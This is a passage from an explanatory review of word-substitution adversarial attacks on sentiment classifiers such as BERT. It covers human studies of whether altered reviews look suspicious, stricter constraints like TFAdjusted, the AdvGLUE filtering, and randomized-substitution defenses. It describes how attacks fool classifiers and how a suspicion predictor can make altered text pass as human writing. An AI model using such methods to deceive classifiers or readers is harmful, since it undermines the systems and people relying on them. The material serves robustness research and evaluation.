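BAE and CLARE drew less suspicion than most of the other attacks, although they were the worst at preserving sentiment. Their masked language models favor words that fit the sentence, whatever those words mean.

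The comparison favors FGA and IGA, because Dyrmishi and colleagues included only texts in which those two attacks had changed at most 20% of the words, but set the limit at 40% for the other seven attacks. They also tried to sample evenly across the range, so more than a quarter of the altered reviews that people judged for suspicion had over 35% of their words changed. TextFooler's own average on MR sentences is less than half that percentage. Suspicion rose with the share of changed words, so readers would probably suspect fewer than 60% of the texts that these attacks typically produce.

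### Which readers notice, and why

Readers' command of English made less difference than one might expect. People with professional proficiency suspected 64.6% of the altered reviews, native speakers 57.0%, and people with limited working proficiency 54.8%. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe the professional group as more accurate, but they give no breakdown for unaltered reviews, so this group may have been more inclined to suspect any review. Native speakers were the most likely to report new grammar errors (45.0%, against 31.7% for those with limited proficiency).

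How clear participants found a review's meaning was the best indicator of whether they would suspect it had been altered. They suspected 86.8% of the altered reviews they rated "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear", which is close to the 21.43% of unaltered reviews they suspected.

The evidence on grammar is harder to interpret. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that grammar errors do not make readers more suspicious. They report that readers noticed errors more often in texts they thought a human had written, and less often in heavily altered texts. The attacks with the most errors when readers saw only the altered text mostly had the fewest when readers also saw the original.

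All three oddities would disappear if the researchers had read the answers backwards. The question was "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so a "yes" means that the reader found no errors, but the researchers seem to have counted it as a report of errors. If so, readers suspected 73.0% of the texts they found ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they found grammatical. This is more plausible, but only the researchers could confirm it. The question about new errors in the table above was worded differently and doesn't have this problem.

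### Degrees of suspicion

Tonni and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate film-review sentences from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the sentence, unaltered) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Unlike a yes-or-no question, this scale distinguishes faint doubt from complete certainty. The study used 603 original sentences and four altered versions of each, from the genetic attack, TextFooler, BAE and a misspelling attack called Pruthi.

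| Source | Average rating | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 2.05 | 17% |
| Genetic attack | 2.23 | 21% |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21% |
| Pruthi | 2.55 | 30% |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35% |

Every average rating is on the human side of 3. Ratings for the genetic attack and TextFooler did not differ significantly from those for the original sentences, although the differences were close to significance (p between 0.06 and 0.07). These readers were much less suspicious than those in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues.

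Tonni and colleagues try to reconcile the two studies by counting every rating from 2 to 5 as suspicion. This makes 71% of the altered sentences suspicious, closer to the earlier survey's 60.33%, but also 61% of the original sentences, about three times the survey's rate. With either way of counting, the gap between altered and original sentences is about 10 points, compared with 39 in the survey. The survey's many heavily altered texts may explain part of the difference.

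The two studies also differ on which attack is less suspicious, BAE or TextFooler, and Tonni and colleagues say they don't know why. Disagreement among raters may contribute. Three people rated each of 315 of the sentences, and the researchers measured how far, on average, a sentence's ratings were from the middle one. Ratings of 1, 2 and 4, for example, are 1, 0 and 2 away from the middle rating, for an average of 1. The highest possible value is 1.33, and the average across all sentences was 0.61. All three raters agreed on only 43 sentences, and they disagreed most about the ones BAE produced.

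Workers' expectations also had a small effect. When Tonni and colleagues told a new group that most of the sentences were altered, the average rating rose from 2.35 to 2.60, but the attacks ranked in the same order.

### Can a program predict suspicion?

The similarity scores that attacks use to preserve meaning barely predict how suspicious the changed text seems. Tonni and colleagues compared suspicion ratings with 11 measures of similarity to the original, including BERTScore, and the strongest correlation was only −0.14, for BLEURT.

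They then trained a program to predict the ratings from the text and 322 numerical features, such as grammar scores and the share of words changed. Its predictions had a moderate correlation of 0.515 with the human ratings. One of the features was a rating from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which made some mistakes. It gave a genuine review a 4 because of the phrase "yawning with admiration", and it gave a 1 to a sentence in which TextFooler had changed the description of a film's images and music from "evocative" and "hypnotic" to "plaintive" and "melodious".

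Even an imperfect predictor can improve an attack. Tonni and colleagues added the predictor to TextFooler as a constraint that rejected any version with a predicted rating above 2.5. In one sentence, TextFooler alone had replaced "skirmishes" with "intermingled", producing "the intermingled for power waged among victims and predators". The constrained attack used "struggles" instead. In 18 of 23 pairs, most of the five judges thought the constrained version looked more like human writing. The constrained versions had an average suspicion rating of 2.26, compared with 2.61 for the unconstrained ones.

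These results are promising, but the test was small. According to the predictor, TextFooler had done especially badly on all 23 texts, so there was more room for improvement than usual. The judges rated only how human the texts seemed, so the test doesn't show whether the constrained versions kept more of the meaning.

### Names, word forms and foreign words

In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) studied three kinds of change that make an altered text seem odd: changed names, wrong forms of a word, and words from another language. In one review, cables imported from "the us and china" became cables imported from "the us and porcelain". In another, "bill" became "lois", the French for "laws".

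The researchers showed people original and altered texts side by side, with the changed words in color, and asked them to rate how close the two were, from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). The average for 1,800 Trustpilot customer reviews was 2.82. It was 3.12 for the 100 reviews with changed names, 2.84 for the 598 with wrong word forms and 2.78 for the 22 with foreign words. Only changed names had a statistically significant effect, and the three types together explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

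TextFooler produced these texts to fool a model that predicts a reviewer's gender, not a sentiment classifier. Its attacks on sentiment classifiers should produce similar oddities, because it draws replacement words from the same embeddings whatever model it targets.

The researchers then added three constraints to TextFooler, one against each type of change, and applied them to the 449 reviews with ratings of 4 or 5. People rated 247 of the new versions closer to the original. This probably overstates the benefit, because ratings on this task vary a lot from person to person. Some of the 449 had a poor rating by chance and would have done better with a second rater even if the text had stayed the same. Having the first versions rated again would have shown how many. The reported fall in the overall average, from 2.82 to 2.54, has a further problem, because the researchers kept whichever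 version of each review had the better rating.

### Misspellings and character edits

Some attacks change letters instead of words. HotFlip began as one of these, though Xu and colleagues tested a version that swaps whole words. The original version uses gradients to estimate which single change would hurt the classifier most. It accepts a change only if the result is not a known word, since turning one real word into another is more likely to alter the meaning. In one example from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news item changed the classifier's label from "World" to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence.

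Readers cope well with small character edits. Ebrahimi and colleagues had crowd workers sort 600 news texts by topic, half of them altered in this way. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the unaltered texts and 85.71% on the altered ones. The researchers argue that people can infer the original word after a few character changes, whereas swapping a whole word is much more likely to change the meaning. When they adapted the attack to swap words in film-review sentences, they allowed only close synonyms and excluded other forms of the same word. Under these limits, the attack fooled the classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had labeled correctly.

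But a test of topic labels shows only that people understood the text. Few people would type "mooP" by accident, so a reader could sort the story correctly and still suspect tampering. A more ordinary typo may not raise suspicion. Tonni and colleagues compare two altered versions of a review that began "graced with the kind of social texture". The Pruthi attack changed "graced" to "gaced", which looks like a typing error. TextFooler produced "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike", which doesn't look like a mistake a person would make.

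On average, however, Pruthi's sentences drew more suspicion than TextFooler's. Tonni and colleagues allowed the attack to misspell up to half the words in a sentence, and readers who forgive one typo may not forgive several. Dyrmishi and colleagues left character attacks out of their survey because people notice them easily and spelling software can often reverse them.

### Tweets and edited prose

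How much an error matters depends on where it appears. Morris and colleagues point out that a sentence could look normal in a young child's homework but suspicious in an academic paper. Someone who alters a plagiarized paper to fool a plagiarism checker has to keep it grammatical. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that grammar may matter more in professional writing, where errors are rare.

Errors stand out less in tweets, where dropped words, slang and typos are common, so an attacker can use misspellings that would look out of place in a newspaper. Subedi and colleagues' attack corrects spelling and deals with slang before it replaces any words, which could make the result look less like a tweet. But even people who type carelessly don't write "a grates, lanky flick", because using the wrong part of speech isn't a typing error.

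These arguments are reasonable, but none of the studies of suspicion tested them, because they all used reviews. Most of the evidence also comes from short texts. Raters in the study by Mozes and colleagues found long IMDB reviews slightly more natural after the genetic attack than before it. Even the genuine film-review sentences in MR look a little odd, because the dataset puts them in lowercase and separates the punctuation from the words. This may be one reason that readers suspected some of them.

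## How many attacks succeed once the criteria are enforced?

An attack success rate includes texts that read badly or no longer mean the same thing as the original. Morris and colleagues asked how much of that success would remain if an attack could make only changes that people accept. They had judges rate the output of two ordinary attacks, used human ratings to choose stricter constraints, and reran TextFooler under them.

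### What judges thought of the ordinary attacks

For each combination of attack and dataset, the researchers drew 100 successful adversarial texts at random, and ten crowd workers compared each one with its original. The two versions appeared side by side in random order, with the differences highlighted. Workers rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues proposed requiring an average of at least 4 (agree).

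TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. Morris and colleagues suspect that TextFooler did better because of its sentence-encoder filter, which the genetic attack lacks. The amount of change may matter as much, since in the original experiments the genetic attack replaced a larger share of the words. On average, only about five of the ten workers chose the most popular answer.

To test suspicion, the researchers showed workers a shuffled mix of original MR sentences and TextFooler's versions, and asked whether each was real or computer-altered:

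| | Judged real | Judged altered |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 814 | 186 |
| TextFooler's sentences | 430 | 570 |

Workers were right in 1,384 of 2,000 cases (69.2%), compared with 50% expected from guessing. They tended to answer "real", but when they called a sentence altered, they were right three times out of four.

### A stricter TextFooler

The new attack, TFAdjusted, searches the same way as TextFooler but applies tighter constraints at every step. To choose the minimum word similarity, Morris and colleagues asked people whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and compared the answers with the words' cosine similarity. They set the minimum at 0.9, compared with 0.5 in TextFooler's code.

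With that minimum in place, they generated texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and collected ten ratings for each of 100 texts per threshold. At 0.98, judges agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. This threshold is not directly comparable with TextFooler's 0.88 because it uses scores from a BERT model trained to judge similarity, not from the Universal Sentence Encoder. TFAdjusted also rejects any change that adds an error LanguageTool can detect.

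The table gives the results for TextFooler and then TFAdjusted, both against BERT:

| | IMDB | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved (1 to 5) | 3.41 → 4.06 | 3.05 → 3.94 | 3.37 → 4.18 |
| Judges' accuracy at spotting altered texts | | | 69.2% → 58.8% |
| Attack success rate | 85.0% → 13.9% | 93.2% → 5.3% | 86.6% → 10.6% |

The success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset. In TextFooler's original test, the ordinary attack cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 13.6%. A success rate of 13.9% would have left it at about 78%. Human attackers in the experiment by Mozes and colleagues also succeeded less often under rules about meaning and grammar, but the drop was smaller, from 86% to 49%.

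The remaining successes are not all valid adversarial examples. An average rating of 4 can include individual texts that judges rejected, and the Yelp average is just below the threshold. LanguageTool misses many wrong verb forms, so a text with no detected errors can still be ungrammatical. Morris and colleagues also didn't ask anyone to label the sentiment of the altered texts, because they expect a text that keeps its meaning to keep its label.

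The paper's appendix shows both attacks on ten randomly chosen MR sentences. TextFooler succeeded on nine. In one, it changed "a story powerful enough to leave the screen sizzling" to "a story pompous enough", and the classifier's new label, negative, seems reasonable. TFAdjusted succeeded on only one sentence, by changing a film's "clever bits" to "clever traits". The classifier had been 60.8% confident in its original label for that sentence, the lowest figure of the ten. A single case proves little, but an attack restricted to small changes probably succeeds mostly on texts near the classifier's decision boundary.

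### Which constraint costs the most?

Morris and colleagues removed TFAdjusted's constraints one at a time to see how far the success rate recovered:

| Constraint removed | IMDB | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| Minimum sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Minimum word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |

Of the three constraints, the minimum word similarity lowers the success rate by far the most. Without it, the attack succeeded on IMDB slightly more often than ordinary TextFooler had, even though each text still needed a sentence similarity of 0.98 and had to pass the grammar check. On MR, the attack succeeded only 52.9% of the time under the same two constraints. This difference fits Morris's observation that a single swap changes a sentence encoder's score less in a long text than in a short one. A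 215-word review can contain many bad swaps and still meet a very high minimum sentence similarity.

The grammar check lowered attack success by only about one point, but that doesn't mean grammar is easy to preserve. The check was tested with the other constraints already in force, and a minimum word similarity of 0.9 leaves few candidates.

TextFooler's lead over the genetic attack disappeared once both had the same constraints. Morris and colleagues measured this on 1,000 MR sentences:

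| | TextFooler's search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| Success under TextFooler's constraints | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| Success under TFAdjusted's constraints | 10.6% | 12.0% |
| Queries per text, TextFooler's constraints | 77 | 3,226 |
| Queries per text, TFAdjusted's constraints | 27 | 4,432 |

Under the strict constraints, the difference in success rate between the search methods is small enough to be chance, and the genetic search used over 40 times as many queries. Changing the constraints shifted the success rate by more than 80 percentage points, compared with at most four for changing the search method.

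Stricter constraints also leave developers with fewer adversarial examples to train on. When Morris and colleagues attacked all 9,595 sentences in their MR training set, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and TFAdjusted only 825. They then retrained BERT with each set added to the original data. Accuracy on unaltered sentences fell slightly with TextFooler's examples and rose slightly with TFAdjusted's. Neither set made the classifier significantly more robust to attack, although Jin and colleagues had reported that such training improves robustness. Results varied widely between training runs, and Morris and colleagues suggest that the earlier experiment may have used only one run per training set.

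### Are the limits too strict?

Hauser and colleagues agree that ordinary attacks allow poor synonyms, but they object to how Morris and colleagues chose their thresholds. The thresholds mark the point where people agree on average that the meaning survives, but some swaps below that point are still good. For example, if people would accept three out of ten swaps with a word similarity of 0.7, a minimum of 0.9 would still reject all ten. An attack that could have succeeded with one of those three would then count as a failure.

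Hauser and colleagues therefore tried milder limits. They also corrected TextFooler's sentence test to compare each new version with the original text, not with the previous version, which stops gradual drift. These are the success rates against an ordinary BERT classifier on Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words:

| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
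| 0.5 | none | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 11.1% |

With TextFooler's own thresholds, the correction alone cut the attack's success rate from 90.5% to 49.2%, so nearly half of its successes on these reviews had depended on drift.

The success rate depends heavily on where the limits are set, and we can't tell from the table which row is right. Hauser and colleagues did not have people rate the texts the attack produced under these limits, which they describe as not particularly strong. The success rates of 25.2% and 42.6% therefore include texts that people would reject. No single threshold fixes this, because any threshold loose enough to keep the good swaps also admits bad ones.

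Human ratings of the ordinary attack's output offer a rough check. TextFooler fools BERT on about 90% of Yelp reviews. Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4% of its successful texts keep their meaning, so valid successes would be under 4% of all attacked reviews. The judges in the study by Herel and colleagues accepted 8% of its Yelp texts, which gives about 7%. TFAdjusted's 5.3% success rate lies between the two, so the strict thresholds don't seem to have discarded many valid attacks on reviews of this kind.

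On MR sentences, judges in the same study accepted 43% of TextFooler's texts, or about 41% of all attacked sentences, compared with TFAdjusted's 10.6%. Some of the gap comes from the more lenient question those judges answered. But Hauser and colleagues' objection is strongest here, since an attack on a short sentence often needs only one or two word swaps, and each has a fair chance of being acceptable.

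### A defense that cuts success below 5%

Hauser and colleagues go further and conclude that BERT is much more robust than the attack literature suggests. They base this conclusion partly on a two-step defense.

The first step changes the training. For every batch of training texts, a program uses gradients to find the 40% of words that matter most to the classifier, leaving out stop words. It replaces each with a neighbor from the counter-fitted embeddings and adds the altered batch to the original one. Attacks tend to choose distant neighbors, so the program favors them too. It picks the replacement v for the word w with probability

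p(v) = (1 − cos(w, v)) / Σ (1 − cos(w, u))

where the sum runs over all the candidates u. If three candidates have similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 to the original word, the numerators are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, and the probabilities are 12.5%, 37.5% and 50%.

In the second step, when the classifier is in use, the program makes eight copies of each incoming text. It replaces a random 40% of the words in each copy, again leaving stop words unchanged, and adds up the classifier's scores for all eight. An attack depends on a few carefully chosen words, and random replacement is likely to remove some of them.

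The table shows the success rates on Yelp, with the classifier's accuracy on unaltered reviews in the last column:

| | TextFooler | PWWS | BERT-Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 90.5% | 33.3% | 49.5% | 97.3% |
| With altered training texts | 29.8% | 10.5% | 16.5% | 97.1% |
| With both steps | 4.4% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 96.6% |

Even the first row shows these attacks as weaker than their published versions, because Hauser and colleagues added a minimum word similarity of 0.5 to PWWS and BERT-Attack, which had none. Without it, both succeeded on more than 92% of the Yelp reviews. This very mild limit removed about half of BERT-Attack's success and nearly two-thirds of PWWS's. It also cut BAE's success from 31.5% to 0.4%, which left almost nothing to defend against.

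Hauser and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the figures below 5%. The attacks searched for texts that fooled the classifier without the second step, which the researchers applied only to the finished texts. In practice, a black-box attacker would query the whole system and look for changes that survive random replacement. The researchers expect this would still be difficult, but did not test it.

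A benchmark of defenses from the same year suggests the difference could be large. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested ten existing defenses and one of their own. One of the existing defenses was SAFER, which also combines a classifier's scores for many randomly altered versions of a text. The attacks could query the complete system. TextFooler succeeded on 57.8% of IMDB reviews against SAFER, compared with 88.8% against ordinary BERT. The team's own defense, which trains the classifier on word embeddings shifted in the most harmful direction, did best, but TextFooler still succeeded on 51.0% of the reviews.

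SAFER is a different defense, and it lacked the special training that provided much of the protection in Hauser and colleagues' defense. The choice of synonyms also matters. Hauser and colleagues drew their training replacements from the same embeddings as TextFooler, whereas Li and colleagues gave attacker and defender different lists, because a real defender can't know which synonyms an attacker will use. When they gave SAFER the attacker's list on news texts, TextFooler's success rate fell from 66.1% to 50.3%.

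The benchmark did not enforce the criteria either. It limited changes to 10% of the words in IMDB reviews but kept TextFooler's usual sentence-similarity minimum, a year after Morris and colleagues had shown that this minimum accepts many attacks that change the meaning. Some of the attacks counted in the 51.0% would therefore fail a human check.

Whether a classifier counts as robust depends on which criteria an attack must meet. If only the sentiment has to survive, ordinary BERT is not robust, because a program can find a word swap that fools it on most reviews, and readers usually see the same sentiment in TextFooler's versions. The results of Morris, Hauser and their colleagues suggest that most of this success disappears once the text must also keep its meaning, though TFAdjusted still succeeded on between one review in 19 and one in seven. Hauser and colleagues argue that a 10–20%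 success rate with valid examples is better than 80–90% with nonsensical words.

### AdvGLUE and what survives a human check

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, filtered the attacks' output instead of tightening the attacks. Their benchmark, AdvGLUE, covers five language tasks, including sentiment on the film-review sentences of SST-2. They ran word substitution, misspelling and paraphrasing attacks against three models and passed the successful texts through a series of filters:

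1. A text that fooled one of the three models had to fool the other two as well.
2. A word-level attack could change at most 15% of the words.
3. Five trained annotators labeled each remaining text, and at least four had to agree.
4. The label they agreed on had to match the original.

On SST-2, TextFooler's success rate fell from 95.38% to 8.97%, SememePSO's from 89.08% to 8.29%, and BERT-Attack's from 39.77% to 4.04%. The detailed figures for sentiment don't bear out the paper's headline claim that around 90% of such texts change the meaning or mislead annotators. Out of every 100 successful texts, the filters removed:

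| Attack | Didn't fool the other models | Too many words changed | Annotators divided | Annotators agreed on another label | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SememePSO | 58.9 | 14.7 | 10.5 | 6.7 | 9.3 |
| TextFooler | 63.6 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 5.4 | 9.4 |
| TextBugger (misspellings) | 64.9 | 22.4 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| CompAttack (a mixture) | 53.6 | 19.9 | 9.9 | 3.2 | 13.4 |
| BERT-Attack | 66.9 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 10.2 |

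Most texts dropped out because they fooled only some of the models, which has nothing to do with how people read them. Only about 22 in every 100 texts reached the annotators, who rejected about 12 of those 22, more than half.

Annotators rejected 63% of TextFooler's texts. Ordinary disagreement explains little of this. The annotators labeled unaltered SST-2 sentences correctly 89.2% of the time, so if their mistakes were independent, at least four out of five would be right on about 91% of those sentences. They rejected only 22% of TextBugger's misspelled texts, which adds to the evidence that readers can work out the intended word more easily from a misspelling than from a wrong word.

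About 26% of the TextFooler texts that fooled all three models passed the remaining filters. If the others would have passed at the same rate, TextFooler's success rate on SST-2 would be about 25% without the requirement to fool several models. That is more than twice TFAdjusted's 10.6% on MR, which contains similar sentences, but AdvGLUE's test is easier to pass. Its annotators only labeled the sentiment and weren't asked whether the meaning had changed. Wang and colleagues also kept texts with grammatical errors as long as annotators agreed on the label. One published example changes "far less funny than the original" to "far smaller funny than the original", which is ungrammatical but still clearly negative.

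The texts that remain are still hard for classifiers. A large BERT model labeled 93.2% of ordinary SST-2 sentences correctly but only 33.0% of AdvGLUE's sentiment sentences, and a large RoBERTa model fell from 96.0% to 58.5%. These scores don't show how common such errors are, because Wang and colleagues deliberately selected sentences that fool models of this type. They do show that some texts keep their sentiment for nearly all readers and still fool several classifiers, which qualifies the claim that BERT's failures are mostly responses to nonsense.

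### Do recent attacks enforce the criteria?

Recent attack papers have mostly not adopted the stricter constraints. The GAversary attack of June 2026, from *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, reduced BERT's accuracy on MR from 84.2% to 19.5%, a success rate of about 77%. TFAdjusted's success rate on the same dataset was 10.6%. GAversary sets no minimum similarity and doesn't restrict parts of speech.

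GAversary's evaluation relies on automatic measures that barely reflect the extra damage. It changed 20.7% of the words, compared with BAE's 13.7%, but its average sentence-encoder similarity was 0.84 against BAE's 0.85. In one output, tears that "cascade over the screen" became crying that cascades "over per screen", although the method is supposed to leave stop words such as "the" unchanged. In another, a "naturally dramatic piece of low-budget filmmaking" became a "naturally whopping" one. The paper recommends GAversary for security tests in which exposing a model's weaknesses matters more than staying close to the original text. That is a legitimate use, but it makes the success rate weak evidence about attacks that must get past a reader.

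Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, judge their method by attack success rate alone. The attack develops its changes on a group of other classifiers, then submits at most ten versions of a text to the target. It fooled BERT on 99.1% of IMDB reviews and Google Cloud's sentiment service on 75.3% of a sample of Yelp reviews. It can change at most 15% of the words in a text, or about 32 words in an average IMDB review. AdvGLUE used the same cap, and its annotators rejected more than half of the word-level adversarial texts that met it.

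The July 2026 study of the LBA attack does more to measure quality, though it sets no minimum that a text must reach. Besides having volunteers and GPT-4o check the labels, Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it could fully understand each altered text. For LBA's attack on BERT, the answer was yes for 38.0% of MR sentences, 32.4% of Yelp reviews and 68.0% of IMDB reviews, the best results among the five label-only attacks compared. They report no figure for unaltered texts, so some of the shortfall may come from GPT-4o's strictness. If only fully understood texts counted, the attack's success rate on MR would fall from 90.7% to about 34%.

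None of these three papers compares its attack with TFAdjusted, which is still used, but mainly in research on defenses. *RTD-Guard* (2026), which presents a method for detecting altered texts, includes it as one of four standard word-level attacks, along with TextFooler, PWWS and BAE.

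## Why is it hard to satisfy all three at once?

To meet all three criteria, a word substitution attack needs to change a word that matters a lot to the classifier and very little to a reader. In an example from *CLINE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2021), a BERT classifier correctly labels "creepy but ultimately unsatisfying thriller" as negative. When "lastly" replaces "ultimately", the label becomes positive, although the reviewer's opinion hasn't changed. But attacks often target words that matter to readers too, and then choose replacements that readers reject.

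### Words that matter to readers too

TextFooler and most later attacks start by changing the words that most affect the classifier's prediction. In a review, these are often the words people rely on to judge the reviewer's opinion, because a classifier that labels nine in ten reviews correctly must have learned many of the cues people use.

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of IMDB reviews without making unnecessary changes. To make negative reviews positive, workers most often removed words such as "bad", "worst" and "waste" and added words such as "great", "good" and "best". The researchers then took about 1,700 training reviews, deleted the passages the workers had changed, and trained classifiers on what was left. A simple classifier based on word counts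 reached 57.8% accuracy, compared with 80.0% when trained on the full reviews. BERT fell from 87.4% to 49.2%, no better than guessing. This suggests that most of what a classifier can learn about sentiment from so few reviews is in the words people would change to reverse it.

The overlap isn't complete, which leaves some room for valid attacks. The simple classifier also treated "romantic", "life" and "has" as signs of praise, and "horror", "script" and "minutes" as signs of criticism. An attack could exploit these words without changing the reviewer's opinion. But replacing "horror" in a review of a horror film changes the facts, and TextFooler doesn't replace "has" because it is a stop word.

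### Few safe replacements

Once the attack has chosen a word to replace, it needs a synonym with the right sense and about the same strength. Chiang and Lee found that the usual candidate sets rarely contain even one synonym in the right sense. In one of their examples, PWWS altered a news report about the poisoning of the Ukrainian politician Viktor Yushchenko, so that a scientist who had "analyzed his blood" now "analyzed his lineage". "Lineage" is a synonym for "blood" only when "blood" means family.

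A replacement word can also be stronger or weaker than the original. Ebrahimi and colleagues give the example of a negative review that calls "Enigma" a good name for a film "this deliberately obtuse". Their attack changed "good" to "terrific", which changed the classifier's label. The sentence is still negative because it praises only the title, but the same swap in a lukewarm review could change how people read it.

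Stricter filters tend to protect one criterion at the expense of another. A high minimum similarity leads attacks to choose other forms of the same word, which keep the meaning but break the grammar. In a headline about a "Chavez Recall Vote", TFAdjusted changed "Vote" to "Voted".

### Words that fit the gap

A masked language model that isn't given the original word has to infer its meaning from the rest of the text, and "bad" fits almost anywhere that "good" does. In a one-sentence review, the most influential word may be the only one that expresses an opinion, so hiding it removes any sign of whether the reviewer liked the film. In a longer review, other complaints nearby make "awful" more likely than "excellent". This may be one reason BAE preserved sentiment far better on IMDB reviews than on the short reviews in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues.

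Removing antonyms from the candidate set helps only with direct opposites. The workers in the experiment by Kaushik and colleagues also turned praise into criticism in other ways. They changed a "highly fascinating" film to a "highly expected" one and added "predictable" to a description of a landscape. An antonym filter would accept "expected" because dictionaries don't list it as the opposite of "fascinating".

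### How the search finds the filter's mistakes

An attack tries many candidates, so even a small error rate in the filter matters. If a filter wrongly accepts 5% of bad replacements and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 bad candidates for a word gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

The attack also keeps only the versions that change the classifier's label, and a version that really reverses the sentiment is much more likely to do that. The figures in this example are invented:

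| | Sentiment kept | Sentiment reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Versions that pass the filter | 900 | 100 |
| Chance that the classifier's label changes | 2% | 60% |
| Versions that count as successes | 18 | 60 |

Although 90% of the versions that passed the filter kept their original sentiment, 60 of the 78 successful attacks (77%) changed it, and in those cases the classifier was right to change its label. If developers improved the classifier so that it mislabeled only 0.5% of the versions that kept their sentiment, there would be 4.5 real successes and 60 false ones, raising the false share to 93%. As the classifier improves, errors in the filter account for a larger share of an attack's apparent successes.

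The ratings that Mozes and colleagues collected for altered IMDB reviews fit this explanation. The successful versions kept their sentiment less often than the failed ones for every attacker with enough failures to compare:

| Attacker | Successful versions that kept the sentiment | Failed versions that kept the sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 58% | 90% |
| Genetic attack | 86% | 98% |
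| BAE | 82% | 97% |

Among texts that kept their sentiment, the genetic attack changed 14.0% of the words in its failures and 6.9% in its successes. BAE changed 9.6% and 4.0%, respectively. Smaller changes therefore don't explain why the failed versions kept their sentiment.

Morris calls texts that fool the filter second-order adversarial examples and thinks they are a minority, partly because people had judged that attacks preserve meaning about 65% of the time. That figure looks like TextFooler's average rating of 3.28 out of 5 converted to a percentage. If so, it doesn't show that 65% of the texts kept their meaning, because 3.28 is close to neutral.

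### "One of the dullest movies"

A review that appears in full in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* shows how differently attacks can fail on the same text. The reviewer recommends a film to anyone who has trouble sleeping, says that the only neat thing in it is the electric planes, and calls it "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen". Raters scored each version from 1 to 5 for naturalness and for sentiment, where 1 is very negative:

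| Version | "dullest movies" becomes | Classifier's label | Naturalness | Sentiment | Main criterion broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | negative | 4.5 | 1.9 | |
| Crowd worker | "simplest movies" | positive | 4.3 | 1.4 | semantic similarity |
| SememePSO | "deepest movies" | positive | 4.3 | 1.0 | semantic similarity |
| TextFooler | "neatest movies" | positive | 4.0 | 1.0 | semantic similarity |
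| BAE | "liest movies" | positive | 3.7 | 1.0 | language fluency |
| Genetic attack | "dullest cinema" | negative | 1.5 | 1.8 | language fluency |

The crowd worker's version is the mildest failure. A simple film isn't necessarily dull, but "simple" still sounds dismissive. The worker also replaced six other words, and changing "boggles the mind" to "amazes the mind" spoils an idiom.

"Deepest" and "neatest" turn the sentence into praise. "Neatest" also contradicts the review's earlier statement that the planes are the only neat thing in the film. The raters still found both versions fairly natural, perhaps because they took the praise as sarcasm.

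"Liest" isn't a word. It is probably the end of one, such as "loveliest", since BERT's vocabulary includes fragments of words. The swap also reduces semantic similarity, because it removes the adjective that described the film, yet a naturalness score of 3.7 suggests that raters took "liest" for a typing error.

The genetic attack kept "dullest" and changed 14 other words. "Pop in this movie", meaning to play it, became "dad in this movie", and "ever seen" became "always observed". The raters recognized the review as hostile but found it very unnatural. The classifier's label didn't change, so the altered review isn't an adversarial example.

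Only three or four people rated each version on average, so small differences in the table mean little. But a sentiment score of 1.0 means that every rater chose the lowest option, even though one sentence now praised the film. Three of the other four sentences are still jokes about falling asleep, which are enough to make the review negative overall. The classifier was therefore wrong to change its label when one word changed. If the altered sentence had stood alone, as in the MR dataset, most readers would have called it positive, and the classifier would have been right.

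### Two criteria without the third

An altered text can meet any two of the criteria and fail the third:

| What holds | What fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment and meaning | fluency | "creepy but lastly unsatisfying thriller" |
| Sentiment and fluency | meaning | the sleepy review with "deepest movies" |
| Most of the meaning, and fluency | sentiment | "tolerant" to "amused" and "sick" to "happy" |

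The last example comes from *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020). In the original review, the reviewer had high hopes for a film despite its bad press, "was extremely tolerant", sat through all of it and "felt quite sick by the end". After two changes, the reviewer was amused and left happy. The new version reads naturally, and 33 of its 35 words are the same.

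Two texts with exactly the same meaning must express the same sentiment. The third row is possible only because judges and similarity scores measure similarity of meaning by degree. A judge asked only whether the two reviews are similar could say yes, since both mention the hopes, the newspaper and the film. An attack's minimum similarity score works in much the same way.

### Short texts and long texts

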